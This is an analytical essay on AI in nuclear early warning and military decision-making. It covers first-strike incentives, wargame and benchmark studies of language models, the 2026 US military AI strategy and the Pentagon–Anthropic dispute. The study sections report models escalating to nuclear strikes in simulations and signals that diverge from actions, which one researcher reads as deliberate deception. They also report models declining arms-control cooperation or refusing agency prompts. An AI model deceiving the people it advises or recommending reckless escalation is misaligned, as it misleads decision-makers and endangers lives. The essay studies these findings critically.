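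Disconnecting one laptop by mistake does little harm, so a poor detector may still be worth having, but disconnecting thousands at once can do far more. In April 2010 a faulty update caused McAfee's antivirus software to mistake a core Windows file for a virus and quarantine it, which left computers around the world restarting repeatedly or cut off from their networks. An attacker who learns what triggers an automatic response could also use it to disconnect an air-defence headquarters on the morning of a raid. Limiting how many machines the software may isolate without a person's approval would reduce the damage from both mistakes and attacks.

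### Imminence and the law on striking first

The UN Charter bans the use of force between states but preserves self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Some governments read those words literally, while others accept force against an attack that is about to happen. The latter usually cite the *Caroline*, an American steamer that British forces burned in 1837 because it was supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the US secretary of state, later wrote that the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

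Even an accurate forecast can fail that test, because the legal case for using force at once weakens as the warning time grows. According to IEEE Spectrum, the KGB wanted six months to a year of warning. In that time a government could negotiate, reinforce its defences or appeal to the Security Council.

In 2012 Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, proposed a looser test that weighs the probability of an attack, its likely scale and whether a later chance to prevent it would arise. The British government endorsed his approach in 2017. Under this test a forecast could count as evidence, but a government would have to explain why it believed the forecast, and a score from a secret neural network would persuade few others. The Security Council has been strict about attacks justified by distant threats. In 1981 it unanimously condemned Israel's bombing of an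 Iraqi reactor, which Israel had defended as preventing a future nuclear danger.

### Persistent engagement in foreign networks

The United States acts earlier in cyberspace than it does with conventional weapons. In 2018 its Cyber Command adopted a policy of "persistent engagement", which means contesting adversaries' operations continuously instead of waiting for an intrusion at home. Its operators enter foreign networks, watch hackers prepare their tools and pass samples of those tools to companies that can block them. The operators sometimes also disrupt the hackers' systems. On the day of the November 2018 elections, Cyber Command reportedly cut off internet access at the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that ran political influence campaigns.

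The base-rate problem is less severe for this form of early action than for a warning of war, because hostile activity in networks is constant and operators can often see the particular tool they are trying to stop. Many of the effects are also reversible, but this can limit the gain. The Russian company, for example, could go back online.

The main danger is that the other side can't tell why the intruder is there. In *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2016), Ben Buchanan argued that access gained for defence or spying looks much like access gained for sabotage. If Russian engineers found American code on a computer that relays nuclear orders, they would have little reason to assume it was there only to gather information. Staying out of such networks would mean losing some intelligence, but would remove the most dangerous misunderstanding.

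### When each side fears being disarmed

The strongest incentive to strike first comes from fear of losing the ability to strike back. Let *S* be the damage a country suffers if its enemy attacks first, *F* the damage if the country itself attacks first, and *q* the chance that the enemy will attack. Waiting costs *qS* on average, while attacking costs *F*. Considering only its own losses, the country gains by attacking if

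*q* > *F*/*S*.

If most of the enemy's nuclear weapons would survive a surprise attack, *F* is almost as large as *S*, and attacking makes sense only if war is nearly certain. If the attack would destroy enough of them to reduce the damage by 95%, the threshold falls to 5%. On this narrow calculation, the alarm that is right 9% of the time would then justify a nuclear war. The enemy can make the same calculation, so its fear of attack also rises, which raises *q* again. The American economist Thomas Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

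To lower the threshold that far, AI and quantum sensors would have to let an attacker find nearly all of the other side's weapons at the same time and destroy them before they move. Against ten submarines at sea, a 90% chance of destroying each one gives only a 35% chance of destroying them all. Raising the chance for each submarine to 99% gives a 90% chance of destroying them all, but a single surviving submarine could still destroy several cities. A submarine travelling at 10 km/h also moves 5 km during a 30-minute missile flight. Quantum sensors show little sign of being able to find submarines across the open ocean. AI that searches satellite images is a more realistic threat to missile launchers on land, although tunnels and decoys would make it harder to find them all.

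An attacker might find it easier to block launch orders than to find the weapons. In the early 1980s, according to the American board, only top leaders could release the codes that unlocked Soviet missiles, so the missiles might not have been launched if those leaders had died or failed to act. A government can reduce that risk by letting officers launch without new orders, or by preparing to launch as soon as its sensors indicate an attack. Preparing to launch on a sensor warning would have made the alarm of September 1983 much more dangerous.

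Mistaken beliefs about technology can have the same effect as real capabilities. Warsaw Pact sources thought American Pershing II missiles could fly 2,500 km, far enough to hit Moscow from West Germany within about eight minutes. Their real range was 1,800 km, too short to reach Moscow. NATO Allied Command Transformation has written that quantum sensing could produce "transparent skies and oceans", while adding that the technology is decades from maturity. A worried planner in Moscow or Beijing may give more weight to the predicted capability than to how far off it is.

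The Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* takes a more moderate view, based partly on interviews and a workshop with experts. It concludes that AI doesn't by itself make nuclear use more or less likely, because governments respond mainly to casualties and damage. But it finds that AI's speed and opacity leave more room for miscalculation. The point about damage seems reasonable for attacks on conventional forces, but it is less reassuring for software that tracks nuclear forces, because such software could frighten a government before causing any damage.

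Supporters of better warning argue that it could calm a crisis. A leader who can see that the other side's bombers are still in their hangars has less reason to fire first, and several days' notice of a real attack leaves time to disperse forces and negotiate. In the formula, reliable reassurance lowers *q*, and protecting one's own weapons reduces what an enemy could gain by striking. The argument is strong if both sides have good warning and weapons that can survive an attack, but it fails if the sensors that give warning can also be used to target the other side's weapons.

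A warning system also has to be able to report that nothing is happening. Vadim Bakatin, the last head of the KGB, mocked RYaN for producing a stream of reports that no country intended to drop nuclear bombs in the next few days. Those reports could have been useful to a frightened government if headquarters had not also ordered its officers to send in alarming news they didn't believe. Governments later found a simpler way to prevent some false alarms. In 1986 European states, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to announce large military exercises at least 42 days in advance, and in 1988 Washington and Moscow agreed to notify each other before launching long-range ballistic missiles.

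## How language models behave in simulated crises

RYaN's computer produced a score that Soviet leaders had to interpret. A language model can go further by drafting options and recommending one. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, so a model is more likely to advise a leader than to replace one. Researchers study simulated crises because there is no public record of a model advising a leader in a real nuclear crisis.

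### Early games between invented countries

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known early simulation. A single language model played eight invented countries that interacted over 14 turns, with each turn representing a day. On each turn, every country chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear strike, and a second model described the consequences. Runs began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no conflict.

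The researchers tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. All five escalated to some degree, often suddenly, and most did so even when the run began peacefully. The simulated countries tended to build up arms, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that peaceful actions were still more common than escalation. The set-up may also have exaggerated a model's tendencies, because every country it faced shared them.

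Max Lamparth and colleagues (2024) had 214 national-security experts and, separately, language models play the same wargame about a crisis between the United States and China, with no nuclear options. The two groups' choices were broadly similar, but the researchers found that the models "can be more aggressive", a qualification that later summaries sometimes omit. They also found that changes to the scenario significantly affected the models' choices.

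### Twenty-one nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer models and longer games. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played in pairs as the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One power had more warheads and the other had far more troops. Each model played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself, making 21 games and 329 turns in total.

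Both sides moved at the same time. On each turn a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention (the signal) and chose an action, which did not have to match the signal. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital. Payne scored them from −95 to 1,000 but showed the models only descriptions. All-out conventional war scored 100, and the lowest option that included a nuclear strike on a military target scored 450.

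In Payne's games, each action at or above 125 on the escalation ladder, the point where a country announces that it is considering nuclear weapons, had a 5–15% chance of an accident that moved it one to three rungs higher. Only the side that had the accident knew it was accidental. With a 10% chance per action, 20 such actions would produce at least one accident 88% of the time, and 86% of the games had at least one.

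| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Games in which it reached 450 or more | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% | Never |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% | Twice, both through accidents |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% | Once, by choice |

The wins don't include games in which a model played against itself. In 95% of all games, at least one side reached rung 450 or higher, which Payne describes as tactical nuclear use. That count seems too broad, because two higher rungs are only threats, one to destroy cities (850) and one to launch a final strike (950). A model that jumped from conventional war to threatening cities would count as having used nuclear weapons without firing any. But all three models did order nuclear strikes in some games.

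After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time.

The signals were also poor guides to the actions. Claude's actions matched its signals 84% of the time at low escalation levels, but went beyond them 70% of the time at levels between 200 and 500. Payne interprets this as deliberate deception, but the game's design encouraged such mismatches because the models had to give a public signal and a private action separately.

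In both games where GPT-5.2 reached all-out war, it had chosen a lower rung, 950 in one and 725 in the other. Payne takes this as a sign that its safety training still restrained it. The choice of 725 fits that interpretation better, because all-out war is the next rung after 950 and any accident from there would lead to it. Under the rules, choosing 950 carried a 5–15% chance of all-out war.

GPT-5.2 also changed the most under a deadline. The median of its highest action per game rose from 175 to 900. All six of its wins against rivals came in the eight games with a deadline, and none in the four without. The chance of this would be only 3% if the wins were spread at random, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But the deadline itself may not be the cause because, as Payne acknowledges, the games with deadlines also had different storylines, including a feared surprise attack and a plot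 to overthrow the government. Claude's median peak was about 850 with or without a deadline, although it had little room to rise.

The models made no concessions in about 650 choices, although the ladder included eight ways to give ground, starting with a purely symbolic gesture. The mildest action any model took was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which models chose 45 times. Payne calls the pattern "remarkable, puzzling, and somewhat alarming".

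### What the rules reward

The game's rules make this less puzzling. On each turn, the side on the higher rung gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two. If one side chose 80 and the other 125, the second gained territory, and the first could win it back only by climbing higher. A side that conceded lost territory unless the other conceded at least as much. The game had no settlement that both sides could accept. It ended when one side won enough territory or surrendered, when the turns ran out, or when both sides launched everything.

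Payne writes that every contest had a decisive winner, but his appendix describes GPT-5.2's game against itself as a stalemate. It lasted 40 turns, neither side went above 125, and the territory barely moved. Diplomats would welcome that outcome, but the scoring system had no way to record it as a success.

A deadline makes escalation more attractive. An opponent can usually retaliate for a nuclear strike on the next turn, but not if the strike comes on the last turn. A side that is behind at that point therefore has a strong reason to escalate sharply. Even a player with no liking for war would make the same move if it understood the rules.

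The scoring also tracked territory and surviving forces but not civilian deaths. Emery (2021), cited by Rivera and colleagues, found that wargames with heavy computer automation were more likely to end in nuclear use. Emery suspected that the computer models left out harms of war that are hard to express in material terms.

The scenario texts pushed in the same direction. According to one, backing down would lead allies to defect one after another. The surprise-attack scenario stated that "the side that strikes first will likely survive and dominate". This text puts *q*, the chance of an enemy attack, close to 1 and makes the damage from striking first (*F*) much smaller than the damage from waiting (*S*). The earlier condition for striking first, *q* > *F*/*S*, is then met, so attacking is the correct answer to the question as posed. Another text mentioned the nuclear taboo and added that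 "all options must be considered", so a model that ignored the taboo was partly following its instructions.

Claude's opening move in the surprise-attack scenario shows that the text didn't determine everything. Claude returned its forces to their starting positions. Its written reasoning cited significant gaps in the intelligence and the risk that acting on it would cause the nuclear exchange that the action was meant to prevent. Petrov had similar doubts about his satellite warnings.

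Payne's best defence is that all three models faced the same rules and behaved very differently. That supports his comparisons between models, but not his claim that models lack a restraint that people have, because he compares them with real leaders since 1945 rather than with people playing his game. People can also be quite warlike in hypothetical scenarios. In survey experiments published in 2017, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino found that a majority of Americans would approve of a nuclear strike on an Iranian city in a hypothetical war. The simplest test would be to have people play by Payne's rules, then have the models play a version that rewards a settlement.

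### Five answers to the same question

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues at CSIS and Scale AI (2026) asked models single questions instead of having them play a game. Their benchmark has 151 scenarios. Of these, 76 are about escalation, and the rest are about arms control, stopping other countries' nuclear programmes, and deciding whether to build a bomb. The researchers varied the countries and added sentences to produce 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times, giving about 380,000 responses.

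In one escalation scenario, an enemy has destroyed half of a country's nuclear arsenal with conventional weapons. The model can recommend not escalating, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear weapons. The researchers shuffled the order of the options each time.

Across the escalation scenarios, the models chose one of the two nuclear options in between 8% (Baidu's ERNIE) and 23% (Zhipu's GLM) of their answers, compared with the 40% expected from random choice. Nearly all of the models' nuclear choices were threats. Each model recommended actual nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

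GPT-5.2 was tested in both studies. It chose actual nuclear use in less than 0.01% of its benchmark answers but reached 450 or more in all of Payne's games with a deadline. Part of the difference comes from counting games instead of answers. At GPT-5.2's benchmark rate of 15% per answer, a model would make at least one nuclear threat in 83% of 11-turn games. But counting games can't explain the actual strikes, because at 0.01% a turn they would occur in about one game in 900. Payne's rules, deadlines and long exchanges evidently led to behaviour that single questions did not. A reassuring benchmark score is therefore weak evidence of how a model will behave in a prolonged crisis.

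The models' answers also varied when the researchers repeated a question. All five runs agreed on only 43% of escalation prompts, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. Agreement across five runs is a strict test, because a model that gives its usual answer 85% of the time will give it five times in a row only 44% of the time. More worryingly, for 24% of prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others, so two staff officers who asked the same question could get opposite advice.

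Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation, but it also recommended using nuclear weapons more often than any other model, in 1.9% of its answers.

A model that was cautious on one subject could be less cautious on another. Claude was among the least likely to choose a nuclear option in a crisis, but it refused to cooperate on arms control in 54% of its answers, more often than five of the other seven models. When asked whether a country should build its own nuclear weapons, every model advised against it at least 99% of the time. The results on stopping other countries' nuclear programmes are less certain because one of the paper's printed examples labels a military operation "no intervention" and doing nothing "high intervention", though this may only be a misprint.

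### Countries, wording and a missing option

Changing the country the models advised had a larger effect than adding alarming sentences. The average rate of nuclear options was 10% for the United States, 20% for Pakistan and 31% for North Korea. GLM's rate rose from 13% for the United States to 55% for North Korea. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because countries have different nuclear policies. Pakistan, for example, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. Some answers for China mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

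The differences could still mislead a government that uses a model to play its enemy. If an American planner has GLM play North Korea, and it threatens nuclear war in half of the simulations, the planner may overestimate the chance of a real attack and see more reason to strike first. The benchmark tested the models' recommendations rather than their predictions, so this risk is plausible but untested.

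To test the effect of framing, the researchers added a sentence saying that the country's survival was at stake and another raising the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike. The nuclear-option rate rose by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 for GPT-5.2 and GLM, but did not change significantly for the other five models. The language a model reasons in may matter more than this framing. Touchent (2026) found in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when he had them reason in Japanese instead of English. Payne's games and the benchmark were entirely in English.

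Multiple choice can also force a model into an answer it wouldn't otherwise give. Jensen and colleagues tested this by adding "None of the above" to a small sample of prompts and asking for an alternative. The models chose "None of the above" in 12 of 64 answers on escalation and 28 of 72 on the other subjects. At least one of two expert reviewers matched 28 of the 40 alternatives to the option the model had usually chosen before. Of the other 12, eight were more restrained or cooperative and four were more forceful.

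The escalation results therefore hold up fairly well, but the arms-control results don't. In 14 of 24 arms-control answers, models rejected the listed options and proposed cooperating under certain conditions. Many of the refusals to cooperate in the main test may have meant that the model would cooperate only if the other side did too, which is how most arms-control treaties work.

### When a person has to decide

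None of these studies put a person and a model in the same decision. Lamparth and colleagues tested experts and models in separate games, Payne's models played only each other, and Jensen and colleagues leave studies of people working with models for future research. Suppose an official acting alone would threaten nuclear force in a share *h* of crises, a model recommends it in a share *m*, and the official gives way in a share *w* of their disagreements, whichever way the model leans. With the model's advice, the official's rate becomes

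*h* + *w*(*m* − *h*).

Suppose a model recommends a threat in 15% of crises, and an official follows the model's recommendation in a tenth of the cases where they disagree. An official who would have made threats in 5% of crises then makes them in 6%, while one who would have made them in 30% makes them in 28.5%. Whether the model increases or reduces the danger therefore depends on how often the official would have made threats without it. If officials followed the model in two-thirds of disagreements, as people did in one automation-bias experiment, the first official's rate would rise to nearly 12%.

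Nobody knows *h* or *w* for real leaders. The value of *m* depends on the country, the wording and the rules of the exercise, and it changes with each new model. Developers have already released successors to all three models Payne tested. Jensen and colleagues add that a deployed system with its own instructions, documents and tools may behave differently from the bare models they tested.

Simulated crises also lack real stakes. A model loses nothing by recommending war, whether in a game or a real crisis, while a leader in a real crisis could lose a city. Human wargames share this weakness because players don't face the consequences of their decisions. A simulation can show that a model's advice changes when someone rewords the question, but not how a frightened president would respond to that advice.

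Researchers could still learn a good deal by giving the same crisis to many teams of serving officials and assigning each team at random to a human adviser, a language model or no adviser. Each team would record its choice before and after hearing the advice. Researchers could then estimate *h* from the teams without an adviser and *w* from the changes in the other teams' choices.

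## What happens when systems are fielded quickly

An experiment with teams of officials would take months, and developers would probably have replaced the model before the results came out. Armed forces have the same problem with most AI. They can wait for good evidence and always use software that is a version or two old, or they can field the current version and learn in use how often it fails.

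### Why each side hurries

When an enemy is first to get a useful weapon, such as a drone that gets through defences, the gap is obvious, and the defence minister has to explain why the country's own forces have nothing similar. Faults in a system fielded early are harder to notice. One that occurs once in 2,000 uses may not appear for a year, and then it may look like bad luck or an operator's mistake. By that time, the officials who fielded the system have had the credit and may have moved to other jobs.

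Suppose countries A and B can each test a new system fully or field it early. If only one fields it early, that country gains an advantage worth 3 and its rival loses 3. A country that fields early also loses 2 through accidents, failed missions and wasted money, whatever its rival does. The table gives A's result first and B's second.

| | B tests fully | B fields early |
|---|---|---|
| A tests fully | 0, 0 | −3, 1 |
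| A fields early | 1, −3 | −2, −2 |

A does better by fielding early whether B tests (1 instead of 0) or also fields early (−2 instead of −3). B faces the same choice, so this is a prisoner's dilemma in which both field early and end up at −2, although both would have been at 0 if they had tested.

Hurrying is worthwhile here only because the advantage (3) is larger than the harm from failures (2), and the advantage is often uncertain. If there is an even chance that the system gives no advantage, the expected advantage falls to 1.5, and each country does better to test, whatever the other does. But officials may undercount the failures. If they notice only half of them, they will put the harm at 1, and both countries will hurry and lose 2 each.

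Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain. Suppose countries A and B have agreed to test, and each will start hurrying if it discovers that the other has cheated. If A cheats and B finds out after one year, A gains 1 in that year and loses 2 in each of the next four, for a total of −7. If B finds out only after four years, A gains 1 in each of those years and loses 2 in the fifth, for a total of 2. Software is easy to hide because a satellite photograph of a missile launcher doesn't show which version of the program aims it.

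Allies can encourage or discourage haste. If an ally refuses to share bases or intelligence with forces that use untested systems, the penalty for hurrying might rise from 2 to 4, which is more than the advantage. An ally that wants everyone to use the newest software has the opposite effect. Pressure within NATO currently seems to favour haste, since Semafor reports that several members are debating whether to relax their limits on autonomous weapons.

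### The American strategy of January 2026

In Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI strategy of 9 January 2026, the Department of War (2026), as the administration now calls the Department of Defense, describes military AI as a race and asserts that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend. The strategy does not estimate either risk.

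It does set deadlines. The newest commercial models must reach the forces within 30 days of their public release, and a supplier's ability to do this is a main criterion for future purchases. Officials had 180 days to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services. Seven "pace-setting" projects had six months to give a first demonstration. One of them is to develop agents for everything from campaign planning to carrying out the kill chain. A board that meets monthly can waive any requirement that isn't set by law.

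The strategy also lists testing and certification in a sentence about eliminating "blockers", which could mean either speeding up tests or skipping them. Skipping them seems more likely, because officials must report speed of deployment, length of the development cycle, usage and effect on missions, but not errors. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes Hegseth saying that the speed measures would become the new benchmarks for programmes across the department.

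There is a reasonable case for the 30-day rule. If a new model waits two years for approval, staff have to keep using an older one that makes more mistakes, and under the strategy units are expected to report problems within days. Testers running 100 trials a day could also complete 3,000 in that time, which is feasible for a program that summarises reports but not for a missile.

The Pentagon has fewer people to judge whether the armed services test their own weapons rigorously enough. In May 2025 Hegseth cut the staff of its operational test office from 94 to 46, leaving 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior executive. Congress created the office in 1983 so that someone other than the services and manufacturers would assess how weapons perform in realistic conditions. Hegseth said that some of its work was redundant and that the cut would save more than $300 million a year.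 The services still run most of the trials, so the cut does not halve the amount of testing.

### Britain, China and India

Since 2022, British policy has required "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Semafor reported in June 2026 that one of the officials considering whether to drop the requirement that people always choose targets had told the Financial Times that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop". The table shows why that argument is persuasive, but also that it is incomplete, because an enemy's carelessness doesn't reduce the harm from Britain's own mistakes. The official would still need to show that requiring a human choice does more harm through lost battles than it prevents by avoiding errors.

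Andy Burnham became prime minister after that report. *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) describes two agreements he made in his first weeks. One gives Britain access to Ukrainian battlefield data for training AI, and the other commits Britain and the United States to making their military systems work together. A separate investment plan allocates more than $6.6 billion to autonomous systems by 2030. As the paper describes them, neither agreement settles whether a person must choose each target, so the 2022 policy presumably still applies.

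China's official statements support both restraint and speed. Its 2019 defence white paper predicted that "intelligent warfare" was on the horizon. In 2021 China told the states that discuss autonomous weapons at the UN that major powers should be prudent with military AI and not seek absolute advantage from it. *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), by Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy of Georgetown University, examined 343 AI-related contracts that the Chinese armed forces awarded in 2020. The contracts are evidence of real purchasing, but they don't show how much of the equipment works. For *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), their colleague Sam Bresnick reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles by Chinese defence experts, who worried about poor data, inadequate testing and unreliable communications. Many of them thought that China was behind the United States. American officials who cite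 China's speed as a reason to hurry may therefore be competing with a rival that also believes it is behind.

India's defence ministry presented 75 AI products at a symposium in July 2022, although this doesn't mean that soldiers were using them. In October 2024, 27 months later, the ministry issued guidelines for evaluating whether military AI is trustworthy. They cover reliability, security, transparency, fairness and privacy.

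### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

The "any lawful use" clause led to the most public conflict so far between an armed force and an AI supplier. According to Defense One (2026), the clause requires AI to meet only the legal standard that applies to any use of force. Anthropic wanted two further limits.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to remove all its restrictions. Anthropic agreed to remove most of them but refused to allow lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could do, and that surveillance law hadn't anticipated what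 AI makes possible. Hegseth held that no supplier should have a veto over military operations. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said Anthropic had proposed that officials call the company in real time to request an exception, which would be a poor arrangement during a battle if his account is right.

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. Otherwise he would either declare it a "supply chain risk", a label meant for possible saboteurs, or use emergency powers to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Together, the threats implied that Claude was both dangerous and indispensable. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. The war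 with Iran began the next day, and American forces used Claude in it anyway, according to a CNBC report cited in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

Hegseth had made the designation under two laws, and the courts have disagreed. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin struck down the designation under the law covering sabotage by an adversary. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could interfere with a model already on military systems. Lin added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

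On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority took seriously the risk that an overly restricted model might shut down during an operation. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that the judges thought it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could supply updates, and decided that this law didn't require malicious intent. The dissenting judge would have required it, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The different laws only partly explain why the rulings conflict. Lin found retaliation for speech, while the appeals court attributed the designation to the failed contract talks.

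On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reports that the government opposed this on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018. Two days after the government's filing, Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was still "definitely" a risk.

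The appeals court's worry has some technical basis. A model's training can make it refuse a request without anyone at the company intervening. In 2025, a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US public health agency until Anthropic helped fix the problem. But the same can happen with any company's model, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other "black box" systems. Its lawyers also argued that AI models are too "enormous and opaque" for the Pentagon to evaluate in the way it evaluates hardware, according to NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). That argument would also apply to the models that Hegseth wants in service within 30 days.

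Other suppliers accepted broader terms. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* allows use for "all lawful purposes", but the company also sets its own limits, including a ban on using its technology to direct autonomous weapons. OpenAI runs the model in the cloud with its own safety software and doesn't supply models to run on devices such as drones. The Intercept (2026) objects that outsiders have no proof that these limits hold. On 1 May 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies. OpenAI, Google, Reflection and SpaceX, which has absorbed xAI, develop their own AI models, while Oracle, Microsoft, Nvidia and Amazon Web Services are better known for software, chips or cloud computing. The agreements cover "lawful operational use" on classified networks, according to Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026).

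OpenAI's written terms are more permissive than Anthropic's, but they seem to give OpenAI more control in practice than Anthropic had. Anthropic couldn't see the military's prompts or enforce its limits on the version it had supplied, while OpenAI says it can check whether the Pentagon crosses OpenAI's limits and update the software that does the checking.

### Depending on a model that someone else controls

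How much a supplier can change depends on where the model runs. If the military holds its own copy, as it did with Claude, the copy stays the same until someone replaces it. Nobody can withdraw it overnight, but it falls behind newer models. If the supplier runs the model in its own cloud, the military always has the current version, but the supplier can change its behaviour, restrict it or switch it off. No company can take away an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, but an enemy can download the same files and practise deceiving it.

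Even a model that never refuses an order can influence what commanders do. The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* argues that commercial models shift decision-making authority by filtering what commanders learn. Under the 30-day rule, new versions arrive often, and each might rank reports differently or leave out doubts that the previous one included.

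Using several suppliers reduces the risk of losing them all at once. If each of eight suppliers had an independent 10% chance of withdrawing in a given year, the chance of losing all eight would be negligible, but the chance of losing at least one would be 57%. The Pentagon would therefore have to switch models more often, and each switch would need new tests. Having eight suppliers also gives less protection than it might seem, since several of those companies mainly sell chips or cloud computing.

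A supplier's government can interrupt the service too. In March 2025 the United States paused intelligence sharing with Ukraine for several days, and the American satellite company Maxar cut off Ukrainian users' access to images bought by the US government. Cole and Wilkinson report that British politicians worry about an American "kill switch". Britain's new partnership with Washington may make its forces more effective but also more dependent on the United States.

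Punishing a company for setting limits on how its AI is used could make the military's supply less secure. In MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, 17 former officials argue that developers will avoid building safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can lead to a ban. The Pentagon can fairly reply that it needs to know in advance what a product will do in war. A contract that specified the limits, the notice period for changes and the tests for refusals would meet much of that need without a ban.

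### What Ukraine gains from speed

The strongest argument for rapid fielding comes from wars in which the enemy adapts quickly. In 2024 Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a US think tank, told Congress that Excalibur, an American GPS-guided shell, had hit 70% of its targets when Ukraine first used it, but only 6% six weeks later because Russia had adapted its jamming. If the hit rate fell by the same percentage each day, it halved about every 12 days.

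If every update restores the original 70% hit rate and the same decline then begins again, the average hit rate is 48% with updates every two weeks and 7% with updates every six months. An army that insisted on six months of testing before each update would therefore have a weapon that almost always missed, even though it had been well tested.

Ukraine has organised its drone production around this problem. Pilots tell manufacturers, often directly, what has stopped working, and engineers change a radio or a program and send it back. Units earn points for strikes they confirm on video and can spend the points on drones in an online market, so more money goes to designs that work. An army that flies a thousand drones a day also gets 3,000 trials in three days, though in varied and uncontrolled conditions.

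Other countries can't easily copy this, because a peacetime army can shorten its development cycle but has no daily record of successes and failures against a real enemy. Ukraine's feedback is also incomplete. Like a miss, a strike on the wrong target earns no points, and it may leave no video for engineers to study.

### What speed costs

In the Ukrainian example, an extra week of tests would lengthen the cycle from two weeks to three and lower the average hit rate from 48% to 40%. If hits were all that mattered, the extra week would be worthwhile only if more than about one in six untested updates would fail completely. Skipping the extra tests may well be sensible for a change to a radio. The calculation is very different for software that selects targets, because a faulty version may kill people whom the old version would not have.

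Frequent updates also outpace training. Under the January strategy, the Pentagon aims to give AI tools to three million military and civilian staff. Briefing each of them for an hour on every monthly update would take 36 million hours a year, the work of about 20,000 full-time employees. The Pentagon won't do that, so an officer who learned last spring where a targeting model goes wrong may be watching for mistakes the current version no longer makes and missing the new ones.

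Allies' systems may also stop working together. NATO's 32 members form 496 pairs, and software that passes target data from one country to another can fail when either country updates its systems. A shared data format reduces the problem because each country can check its software against the format instead of against 31 other countries' software. The January strategy requires open interfaces, which should help if allies adopt the same ones.

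The more widely a system is used, the more likely the enemy is to capture a working copy. If each drone has a 1% chance of coming down intact where the enemy can recover it, the chance that the enemy has at least one is 63% after 100 flights and 95% after 300. In the summer of 2026, Ukrainian specialists found code on a Russian drone that let them see what the drone was looking for. An army that fields its best software early may give the enemy a chance to learn how to defeat that software before a more important battle.

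### Keeping the speed and limiting the harm

Starting with a narrow use is often the easiest precaution. An air force could first let new software intercept uncrewed aircraft over the sea, where a wrong identification is less likely to kill anyone, and require new evidence before using it over a city. This also lets the software enter service sooner, but the precaution fails if commanders expand its use during a crisis without that evidence.

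A second approach is to release an update to a small part of the force first, which catches common faults quickly but gives little protection against rare ones. If 100 drones out of 10,000 receive the update and each flies once a day for a week, a fault that occurs in 1% of flights would appear about seven times, compared with about 700 times if every drone had the update. A fault that occurs once in 10,000 flights would have only a 7% chance of appearing during that week.

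For decision-support software, staff can run the new model alongside the old one without acting on the new model's output. At 200 detections a day, they would have 3,000 comparisons after 15 days, within the Pentagon's 30-day deadline. They would still have to investigate the disagreements, and they wouldn't notice errors that both models make. The method also can't show how an enemy would respond to the new model.

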